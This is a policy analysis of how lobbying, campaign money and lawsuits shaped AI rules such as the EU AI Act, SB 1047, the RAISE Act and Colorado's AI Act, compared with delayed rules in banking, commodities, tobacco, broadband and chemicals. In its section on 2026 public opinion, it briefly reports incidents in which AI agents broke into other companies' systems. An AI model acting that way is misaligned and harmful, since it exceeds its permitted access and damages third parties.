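A comparison with rules that nobody lobbied against would help show whether lobbying causes delays. Suppose companies lobby to delay 20 rules, and legislators delay eight of them. If legislators also delay eight of 20 similar rules that drew no lobbying, the lobbying probably achieved very little. If they delay only two of those, lobbying may explain about six of the eight delays. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies may choose to fight rules that legislators already dislike.

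Documents can be more convincing in a single case. If a company sent a legislator an amendment before anyone else had proposed it, and the same wording appeared in the law, the company very likely influenced the law. Investigators can use interviews and news reports to work out where to look for such documents.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also use their own safety work to argue that the law should wait. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how a company can do this by publishing tests for dangerous abilities and promising certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level. Outside evaluators and government institutes help with the tests, which makes the arrangement look scientific. Legislators may then decide that they need no law, or write one around the company's tests and promises.

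They compare this to *backburning*, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn. Similarly, a voluntary policy could use up legislators' interest in a binding one.

Their examples include Anthropic's 2024 comment on SB 1047 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should help to develop the tests. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts some of it, though not high-risk systems or banned uses. Google also argued that some privacy techniques would make it hard to meet the Act's data requirements, but the Act does not explicitly exempt those techniques.

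Yew and Judge explain how regulatory capture could happen, but they don't show that it did, because they don't trace any official's decision to the safety work. They also don't claim that the work is useless or insincere.

An argument can help a company and still be correct. AI testing was immature in 2024, and members of Congress who were not selling AI models made the same point. One way to judge a company that makes this argument is whether it later accepts any binding rule. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, although that law required much less than SB 1047 would have.

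### What companies tell regulators in writing

Wagner's theory suggests looking at what companies send to agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had marked by hand.

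In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which businesses overwhelm agencies with evidence. They added that the lack of evidence in companies' comments is inconsistent with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

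However, the study only partly tests Wagner's theory, which is about volume. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed one of the main ways a company could overwhelm an agency. They also left out attachments to the comments, such as reports. And they included only dockets that led to a published government response, so a proposal that an agency quietly dropped would probably be missing.

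A comment's presence in the public record does not show that it changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they cite found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have more influence on final rules than other commenters do. Companies that can contact officials directly may not need to put their best arguments in public comments.

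### Lobbying and election money

AI lobbying has grown quickly. In Washington, 120 percent more lobbyists worked on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

These figures show how hard companies tried to influence policy and how much access they had, but not what they gained. The figures also count lobbyists who disagree with each other. For example, a software company that wants developers to carry the legal risk and a developer that wants its customers to carry it may both hire lobbyists for the same bill.

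Election money is also hard to interpret. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups that supported Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 that summer, and he had many other interests in the election, including his rocket and electric car businesses.

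In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new *super PAC* called Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta funded its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures cover money raised early in the campaign, not each side's total spending.

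In November 2025, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. New York's legislature had passed the strict version of the bill five months earlier, and Governor Hochul, who negotiated the cuts to it in December, was not the target. The campaign against Bores therefore doesn't explain the cuts very well, although it may have reminded Hochul how much the industry was prepared to spend.

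His race would be a poor test of the money's influence, whatever the result. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and some Manhattan Democrats might like a candidate more because technology investors oppose him. The bigger effect could be on politicians elsewhere. If a legislator in another state reads about the campaign and decides not to sponsor an AI bill, there is no vote to count, and the committee has spent nothing on that legislator.

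By early December 2026, the spending had still not achieved its main aim of getting Congress to override state AI laws. That is some evidence against the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which the side that pays more gets the policy. It is also consistent with Peltzman's version, in which politicians stop helping an industry once another favour would lose them too much support.

### Testing the European delay

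Companies openly asked the EU to postpone its high-risk rules, and it did. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* describes the high-risk provisions as "falling victim to AI hype". But the technical standards were late, which gave the EU a reason to postpone the rules regardless of what companies wanted.

The AI Act names two public interests, the uptake of trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A fair reading is that the duties should begin as soon as companies have a practical way to meet them. By that measure, some delay served the public, but a long delay for companies that could already comply did not. The later dates clearly moved policy toward what the industry wanted, so most of the dispute is about whether industry influence caused the delay.

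Late standards and lobbying would each lead one to expect somewhat different results:

| | If late standards were the cause | If lobbying was the cause | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No delay, because their duties did not depend on these standards | A delay, as executives had asked | No delay |
| High-risk systems that companies can assess themselves | A short delay, or some duties on time | A long delay | A delay of 16 months |
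| AI in machinery | A delay only | A lasting exemption | Largely removed from the Act's direct reach |

The first row supports the standards explanation. The second is ambiguous, because a single date for all stand-alone systems is also easier to administer. The third fits lobbying better. Missing standards can justify a later date, but not removing machinery from the Act permanently, and business groups had asked for exactly that kind of change.

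Lobbying could also have caused the standards to be late, if companies used their seats on the committee that wrote them to slow it down. The companies would then have created the excuse for the delay. But only one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that companies were obstructing standards bodies. Minutes showing that company representatives repeatedly blocked finished drafts would be much better evidence.

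Present evidence does not show that regulatory capture caused the delay itself. The machinery exemption is a better candidate for an example of capture, although the public will lose little if the Commission writes equally strong requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. If those requirements are weaker or late, the accusation will be easier to support.

### Are the safety rules themselves a form of capture?

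Some opponents of AI safety laws make the reverse accusation, that large developers want strict rules to hold back smaller competitors. This would be the kind of capture Stigler originally described, and it is worth taking seriously. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and licensing is a classic way to keep rivals out.

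A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues about a subtler form of capture, in which a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, because several leading developers had published safety policies before California required them.

Fixed costs also fall more heavily on smaller firms. If a safety plan and its staff cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a law with a fixed computing threshold will cover more firms, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper.

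But the state laws on frontier models exempt most start-ups from their main duties. Complying also costs little compared with competing at all. A company that can pay $1 billion for a training run can probably afford another $5 million for a safety plan. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

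The large companies' behaviour doesn't fit the accusation very well either. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047, even though the bill covered only a very narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI opposed it a year after Altman asked for licences. Only three of the 17 interviews in the study by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy against competitors.

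Anthropic is the difficult case because it has supported several safety laws and paid for a political campaign in favour of them. It may believe that the laws reduce the danger from AI, or expect them to cost its rivals more, or both. Its motives matter less than what the laws do, because a critic alleging capture would still have to explain how requiring companies to publish a safety plan harms the public.

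The accusation of regulatory capture is more convincing for rules that affect open models. SB 1047's liability for modified copies would have burdened companies that publish their model weights much more than those that keep them private. A closed developer could have benefited from that rule even if its drafters were concerned only with safety.

Ball argues that a single government regulator for AI would be a poor choice, partly for reasons of political economy. He would let private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He wants several certifiers to compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

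Private certifiers can be captured too. Wei and colleagues note that auditors may lack independence from the companies they assess, and that the two often attend the same events. If a developer can choose between a certifier that takes six months and one that takes two weeks, the government needs its own experts to check the quality of both.

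## What happened to rules in other industries before they took effect?

Banks, commodity traders, internet providers, cigarette makers and chemical companies have all fought rules before they took effect, and the outcomes are now known. The table lists six American cases. They are well known partly because the fights were dramatic, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

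| Rule | Adopted | Due to apply | Who intervened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving risky swaps out of insured banks | July 2010 | July 2013, then July 2015 | Congress, December 2014 | Narrowed to a small remnant |
| Limits on commodity positions | October 2011 | October 2012 | A federal judge, September 2012 | Cancelled, with a replacement from 2022 |
| Picture warnings on cigarettes | June 2011, again in March 2020 | September 2012, then June 2021 | Federal courts | Cancelled, then postponed |
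| Broadband privacy | October 2016 | Main duties from December 2017 at the earliest | Congress and the president, April 2017 | Cancelled |
| Chemical accident prevention | January 2017 | In stages, March 2017 to March 2022 | The agency that wrote it | Postponed until a court objected, then largely cancelled |
| California's consumer privacy law | June 2018 | January 2020 | The legislature, then voters | Applied on time, later strengthened |

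### A bank rule and a spending bill

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required banks to move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies without insured deposits. A *swap* is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like the price of oil. Lenders charge an insured bank less than they would charge a stand-alone trading company. If a swaps business borrows $10 billion at 2 percent through an insured bank but would pay 2.5 percent as a separate company, moving it adds $50 million a year in interest. Marcus Stanley of the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform argued that swaps "shouldn't get a public subsidy" of this kind, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013).

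Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned that the clause could weaken the financial system by moving swaps out of supervised banks. Citigroup's *Strengthening Financial Reform* also argued that the clause would not make the system safer, and said it would push "most derivatives transactions" out of banks. The second claim was an exaggeration, because the clause let banks keep their interest-rate and currency swaps, which made up most of the market by face value.

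In 2013 the House considered H.R. 992, a bill to undo most of the clause. Reporters obtained a draft that Citigroup's lobbyists had offered to legislators, and New Hampshire Public Radio reported that 70 of the House bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations. Americans for Financial Reform quotes the New York Times as finding that two key paragraphs "were copied nearly word for word" from a draft by Citigroup and two other banks. The line count doesn't show how important those lines were, but few AI cases have such direct evidence of who wrote a text.

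The House passed the bill by 292 votes to 122, according to Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013). MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) found that the 70 Democrats who supported it had received more money from Citigroup and other financial institutions than the 119 who opposed it. This may only be because banks give money to politicians who already agree with them.

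The Senate never voted on H.R. 992. Its supporters instead put the change into a $1.1 trillion spending bill in December 2014. American Banker's *Battle over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters* describes how Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, tried to remove it. They failed, and President Obama signed the bill on 16 December. Banks still had to move certain swaps based on pools of loans, but little else. A Citigroup lawyer, Howard (2015), later described the provision to Warren as "formerly H.R. 992", which confirms that the spending bill continued the earlier effort.

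Regulators had made this easier by letting banks wait until July 2015 to comply, two years after the clause formally took effect. The clause was also obscure. *The Lincoln assassination, pt II*, whose title refers to the senator behind the clause, notes that Time called it one of the Act's "vital organs" while the New York Times thought its impact "was always going to be slight". Few legislators will risk a government shutdown over a rule that most voters have never heard of. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was also part of a must-pass bill, but it threatened laws that musicians, parents and state officials already cared about.

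### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel a federal rule directly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, which then has roughly 60 days of session to pass a resolution against it. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority because opponents can't prolong the debate. The resolution cancels the rule if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

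Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most after a new administration takes office. If an agency finishes a rule in roughly the last 60 days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to reject it. Until 2017 Congress had used the Act successfully only once, in 2001, against a rule on workplace injuries.

The Federal Communications Commission adopted broadband privacy rules on 27 October 2016 by a vote of 3 to 2. The rules would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing history and location. Providers objected that websites such as Google and Facebook could collect similar data under looser rules. Their complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but Congress could have fixed the problem by regulating the websites too.

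The Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the rules on 23 March 2017. The House followed by 215 votes to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April. The duty to ask for consent would not have taken effect for at least another eight months.

The Act also bars the agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form, or adopting a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law that specifically allows it. A resolution under the Act can therefore bind agencies for decades, whereas the next administration is free to try again after an ordinary repeal.

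The Act doesn't define "substantially the same". In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a newer rule requiring telecommunications companies to report data breaches, even though the cancelled 2016 package had also covered breach reports. The court compared the new rule with the whole package and found them different enough. The ban on similar rules may therefore be narrower than agencies feared, but an agency could still avoid a subject rather than spend two years on a rule that a court might throw out.

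The Congressional Review Act covers only federal agency rules, so Congress can't use it against state laws such as California's frontier AI law or the consent rule that Maine passed for internet providers in 2019. But if Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a later Congress could use the Review Act to cancel the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's ban on similar state requirements would remain, and Commerce could not reissue substantially the same requirements.

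### Two weeks before the limits began

A *position limit* caps how many contracts for a commodity one trader may hold, to keep heavy speculation from distorting the price of commodities like wheat or oil. In Dodd-Frank, Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to set limits within 180 days for some commodities and 270 days for farm products. The commission published its proposal after the first deadline passed. It adopted the final rule, covering 28 commodities, by a vote of 3 to 2 on 18 October 2011.

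Michael Dunn, the commissioner who cast the deciding vote for the rule, had feared that the limits it set were "a cure for a disease that does not exist", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *International Swaps and Derivatives Association v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012). He voted for them because he believed that Congress had left the commission no choice.

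Two financial trade associations sued over the position limits rule on 2 December 2011, and Judge Robert Wilkins struck it down on 28 September 2012. The first limits were to apply two weeks later, on 12 October, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Vacates Position Limit Rules* (2012).

The statute said that the commission "shall" set limits, but also "as appropriate", and it referred to the standards of an older provision that allowed limits the commission found "necessary". The commission argued that Congress had already decided that limits were needed, while the associations argued that the commission first had to establish this for itself. Nineteen senators supported the commission's reading, but Wilkins found both readings plausible and did not choose between them. He sent the rule back for the commission to interpret the law using its own expertise,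 which it had never done because it had insisted that the law was clear.

Wilkins could have left the rule in place while the commission repaired its reasoning. He cancelled it partly because it had not yet taken effect, and cancelling it then would cause "far less disruption" than doing so later. Opponents therefore have a legal reason, as well as political ones, to attack a rule before it takes effect. CFTC's *Position Limits (Vacated)* records that the ruling spared only the amendments to existing limits on farm commodities, and those amendments had raised the limits.

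The commission appealed (CFTC, 2013) but then started again, making three more proposals in 2013 and 2016. It withdrew them in 2020 and adopted final rules that October. *Derivatives Position Limits* (Futures and Derivatives Law Report, 2021) calls these rules the commission's fifth attempt. Under *Position Limits for Derivatives* (CFTC, 2021), limits on 16 newly covered commodities began in January 2022, and limits on equivalent swaps began in January 2023. The delays gave traders about nine more years before the first set of limits applied and about ten before the second.

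In the new rule, the commission accepted that it had to find limits necessary and explained why they were. It is unclear whether a similar explanation would have saved the 2011 rule, because Dunn might not have voted for a rule that included it. An order from Congress can lead officials to adopt a rule they doubt, but their doubts can then leave it poorly defended in court.

### Fifteen years of cigarette warnings

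Cigarette makers have delayed picture warnings for even longer. In June 2009 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require colour pictures of smoking's effects on the top half of each pack. The FDA chose nine images in June 2011 and gave companies until 22 September 2012 to print them.

Five tobacco companies sued over the FDA's rule requiring picture warnings on cigarette packs, arguing that the government was forcing them to spread its message against their own products. A judge blocked the rule in November 2011, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down by 2 votes to 1 in August 2012, four weeks before it was due to apply. The majority wanted evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA had estimated that they would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which it could not statistically distinguish from zero.

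The FDA took more than seven years to replace the rule, and finished only after health groups won a court order setting a deadline. The new rule, issued in March 2020, had 11 warnings, and its purpose was now to inform people about the risks of smoking. That was easier to defend because the FDA no longer had to prove that the pictures would make people quit.

A Texas court nevertheless postponed the rule repeatedly at the companies' request, then struck it down in December 2022. An appeals court reversed that decision in March 2024, finding the warnings factual and constitutional, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case that November. But the companies had also argued that the FDA had violated procedural rules, and in January 2025 the Texas judge postponed the warnings again while he considered that claim. Companies still did not have to print the warnings more than fifteen years after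 Congress had ordered them.

The companies lost their main constitutional argument against the second rule but still delayed it by years. A lawsuit with several claims can delay a rule even if most of them fail. xAI's suit against Colorado's original AI Act also combined a compelled-speech claim with several others.

### The agency that postponed its own rule

In April 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded, killing twelve first responders and at least two other people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then rewrote its rules on chemical accidents, and issued the new rules on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. Plants would have to coordinate with local firefighters, investigate accidents more thoroughly and, in some cases, hire outside auditors. The coordination requirement was to begin in March 2018, and most of the other requirements in March 2021.

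The new administration delayed the rule's effective date three times, by a week, then by 90 days, and then by 20 months, to 19 February 2019. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for at most three months while reconsidering it. To get around that limit, the agency relied on its general power to set dates that ensured companies complied "as expeditiously as practicable".

In *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), the D.C. Circuit threw out the 20-month delay. It held that a general power cannot override a specific limit, and that the EPA's reading "makes a mockery of the statute". The agency had said why it wanted more time to reconsider the rule, but did not explain why companies needed longer to comply.

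The judges also found that the EPA had contradicted itself. The agency claimed that the delay would save companies substantial costs, but also that the delay changed almost nothing because most duties started later. If companies would have spent money preparing, the delay deprived the public of those preparations. The court measured this loss against the rule as adopted, rather than against no rule at all.

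The rule was open to criticism over its cost. When the EPA proposed it, the agency estimated that the rule would cost $131.2 million a year and that accidents caused $274.7 million a year in damage at the plants. Counting only that damage, the rule would have had to prevent about 48 percent of it to pay for itself, and the EPA could not say how much it would prevent. The damage figure left out other losses, such as emergency services and harm to nearby property. But doubts about costs were a reason to amend the rule, which the court said the EPA remained free to do.

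In August 2017, the court refused the challengers' request to suspend the delay while it considered the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA 2017 Risk Management Program*. By the time the court ruled, on 17 August 2018, the delay had lasted almost fourteen of its twenty months. Earthjustice's *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule* counts more than 58 major incidents during the delay. The delay probably caused few of them, because most of the prevention duties were not due until 2021, but the figure shows how common such accidents are.

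The EPA had already started a lawful repeal. Akin Gump's *Stay or Go* reports that the agency proposed in May 2018 to rescind or revise almost all the new requirements. The agency completed the process in December 2019, so most of the main prevention duties never applied. A later administration restored many of them in 2024, and in March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the restored duties. Courts can stop an agency from using delay as a substitute for repeal, but they can't protect a duty from lawful repeal if it only applies after the next election.

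### California's privacy law

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy law on California's November 2018 ballot. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in time, with no votes against it.

Technology companies disliked both versions, but they had a reason to prefer the legislature's, because legislators could amend it by a majority vote. Amending the ballot version would have required a 70 percent vote in each chamber.

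Companies then lobbied to narrow the law during the eighteen months before it applied. Legislators postponed enforcement by up to six months and exempted most data about employees for a year. But the main rights, such as learning what data a company holds and telling it not to sell that data, applied from 1 January 2020. In March 2020 dozens of businesses and trade groups asked the state attorney general, Xavier Becerra, to delay enforcement until 2021 because of the pandemic. He refused and could begin enforcement on 1 July, even though his detailed rules weren't final until August.

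In November 2020, 56 percent of voters approved a second initiative by Mactaggart. It created a dedicated privacy agency, added protections for sensitive data, and ended the automatic cure period. It also exempted more small businesses and required that any later amendment further the law's privacy aims. Some privacy advocates opposed the initiative because they thought it too weak.

Even this law faced another delay. In 2023 the California Chamber of Commerce persuaded a court to postpone enforcement of new rules under the initiative until March 2024. An appeals court reversed that decision a few weeks before the delay would have ended.

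The law survived largely because companies would have faced a stricter proposal, one harder to amend, if they had defeated the 2018 bill. Opponents of the other five rules could usually expect that winning would leave things as they were.

### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI?

In all these industries, companies knew more about their products than officials did. Citigroup could offer legislators a finished text partly because few people outside the banks understood swaps well enough to write one. AI developers have a similar advantage.

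In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson goes further, arguing that legislators can't gather the knowledge they need to regulate fast-moving technology, and that panics over inventions from the printing press to the elevator produced poor laws. He would mostly rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and similar wrongs. The commodity case gives him some support, because three commissioners imposed limits without establishing that speculation was a problem.

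The chemical rule, by contrast, is evidence that officials can build their own expertise if they learn about failures. A separate federal board investigates chemical accidents, and it sent the EPA a 50-page letter with dozens of recommendations. This is an argument for making AI developers report incidents before anyone writes more detailed rules.

Laws that depend on further rulemaking are vulnerable to delay, both in AI and in other industries. The CFTC missed the deadline Congress set for its rules, and the FDA needed a court order to finish its second set of warnings. Colorado's AI law also depended on rules from the attorney general, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems depended on technical standards.

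Changes of government also matter. The broadband and chemical rules each came in the last months of a presidency and ran into trouble within weeks of the next one starting. The same happened to the AI Diffusion Rule eight years later.

### Where does the comparison fail?

AI developers that publicly ask for regulation are less unusual than many people think. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that required picture warnings, and it did not join the companies that sued over them in 2011. Citigroup called itself "a strong supporter of financial reform" while it worked to remove the clause on swaps. A general statement of support is therefore weak evidence of how a company will treat a particular requirement. Anthropic's support for a specific bill, California's SB 53, is more informative.

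Competition between countries was also a concern with earlier rules. Dodd-Frank required the CFTC to try to prevent its limits from driving trading to foreign exchanges. But a country that loses a commodity market mostly loses money and jobs, while an AI company can present a delay as a matter of national security.

Another difference is who can sue when officials unlawfully delay a rule. In US federal court, a challenger must show a concrete injury. In the chemical case, the United Steelworkers union could do so because about 25,000 of its members worked in plants covered by the rule. Washington State could cite the $370,000 it had spent on a refinery explosion. Delaying a rule on hiring software might also harm identifiable people. But if the Commerce Department unlawfully postponed a rule on catastrophic AI risks, almost everyone would face the same uncertain danger, and courts are reluctant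 to hear complaints that everybody shares.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank rules written after the 2008 crisis into a proposed warning system for AI that companies use internally. Banks must hold larger financial cushions when lending surges, and the proposal would similarly require stronger safeguards when AI capabilities surge. The largest difference from banking is speed, because the proposed system would review recent trends over weeks to a few quarters instead of multi-year cycles.

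The commodity limits took effect more than nine years late but still covered familiar products such as wheat and oil. An AI rule delayed that long might cover the wrong systems. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in nine years, so any fixed computing threshold in the rule would be badly out of date.

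## Which conditions decide the outcome, and how can lawmakers protect a rule until it applies?

Attacks on a rule fail most clearly when legislators would have to weaken it in a recorded vote while the public is paying attention. Of twelve attempts in AI and other industries, ten succeeded at least in part. In the two that failed, the rule's opponents faced both a recorded vote and public attention.

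### Twelve attempts compared

The table answers six questions about each attempt:

- *One decider*: Could one official, agency or court do it without the legislature?
- *Unfinished rules*: Was the rule still waiting on standards or detailed rules when opponents attacked it?
- *Legal doubt*: Did the rule have a legal weakness that no court had tested?
- *Recorded vote*: Did legislators have to vote on this rule, on the record?
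- *Prominent*: Were many people outside the affected industry following the issue?
- *Sponsors lost*: Had the rule's own sponsors wavered or left office?

| Attempt | Outcome | One decider | Unfinished rules | Legal doubt | Recorded vote | Prominent | Sponsors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Failed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado's AI Act | Cancelled and replaced | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
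| EU high-risk duties | Postponed, partly narrowed | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 | Cancelled | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Narrowed and postponed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Cancelled | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bank swaps clause | Narrowed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Commodity position limits | Cancelled, replaced years later | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
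| Cigarette warnings | Cancelled, then postponed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Broadband privacy | Cancelled | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical accident rule | Postponed, then largely cancelled | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| California's privacy law | Applied on time | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. New York's legislators voted on the cuts to the RAISE Act, but only after the governor had secured them. Congress voted on the final change to the swaps clause only as part of a huge spending bill. President Obama signed both the original clause and the bill that undid most of it, which counts here as wavering.

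The six attempts that a single official, agency or court could decide all succeeded. Three of the five that needed a recorded vote also succeeded, so requiring a vote is weak protection on its own. For example, Congress cancelled the broadband privacy rules in a public vote after the party that wrote them had lost power.

Unfinished rules gave opponents in Colorado and Europe a respectable reason for delay. But California's privacy law applied on time even though the attorney general had not finished his detailed rules. An untested legal weakness helped opponents in all three cases that had one. In Colorado it helped even without a court ruling, because the lawsuit led to an agreement not to enforce the law.

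### Two lopsided votes

US senators voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws from the moratorium. Ten months later Colorado's senators voted 34 to 1 to replace one of those laws, and the state House agreed by 57 to 6.

The moratorium threatened laws that already had defenders, and it offered those defenders nothing in return. A senator who voted for it would have had to explain that to constituents.

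By the time Colorado replaced its AI Act, hardly anyone still objected. The governor's working group had unanimously recommended the replacement, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Hearing records from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) show that the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and a disability rights coalition testified in favour. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original Act, called that Act "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He said of the replacement, "Everybody lost and everybody won", according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

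The Senate held its final vote at 1:30 in the morning "with little pomp", according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). The late hour is not evidence that lawmakers were hiding the vote, since the session was about to end and the fight had been public for two years. By then the people who had fought over the Act had made a deal, and nobody was asking voters to take an interest.

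The original Act would have taken effect on 30 June if the legislature had done nothing, which gave its defenders one advantage. A similar threat had worked in California, where companies accepted a privacy law to avoid a stricter ballot measure. But Colorado's attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the original Act, so companies had much less to fear from it.

### When few people are watching

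The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how companies in Europe and Japan influenced the rules on corporate takeovers. He concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". *Salience* is how much the public cares about an issue.

When few voters are watching, politicians tend to leave a technical subject to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that managers dominated. The committee preserved companies' defences against hostile bids, which was what the managers wanted most, although it could be mistaken for a failure. Press coverage can make politicians less likely to leave such subjects to experts, because it makes them think voters will notice what they do.

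Larger studies have had similar results. The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position. He found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. *When and why does business lose* compares the positions of more than a thousand organisations on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business did worse overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when there was little disagreement among interest groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

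The recent European cases fit that result fairly well. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive without a vote in Parliament. When the Commission tried to end the registration requirement for some AI systems, Parliament had a full say and the requirement stayed.

But attention doesn't always hurt companies. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations persuaded the public that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. The associations were united, and the press repeated their argument. AI companies are divided, with Anthropic funding one side of the American campaign and OpenAI's president funding the other. Culpepper also warns that voters who no longer see the same news can't easily hold politicians to account.

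In the table, all seven attempts against obscure rules succeeded. Of the five attempts against prominent rules, three succeeded, all through a governor or a court. Public attention therefore seems to protect a rule mainly when opponents need legislators' votes. Federal judges are not elected, and a governor can win re-election on other issues after vetoing a popular AI bill.

### What voters wanted in 2026

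By autumn 2026 most Americans wanted more AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent did, up from 60 percent in December 2025, and that most Republicans did too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a third poll, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast but few thought either party was better at dealing with it.

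Polls offer only weak evidence that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, shifted public opinion about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, sampling error alone could produce a change of nearly four points.

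The incidents got people's attention, since 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the main official response by the end of September was a voluntary accord with no penalties. Illinois had passed its audit law before the largest break-in, so a state can strengthen oversight without a scandal to prompt it.

General support for regulation didn't protect particular rules. Voters can want AI regulated without knowing about specific requirements such as impact assessments. In December 2025, when 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, New York's governor secured the cuts to the RAISE Act. Colorado replaced its Act five months later.

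Legislators can also find support for either side in the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

#### Data centres on the ballot

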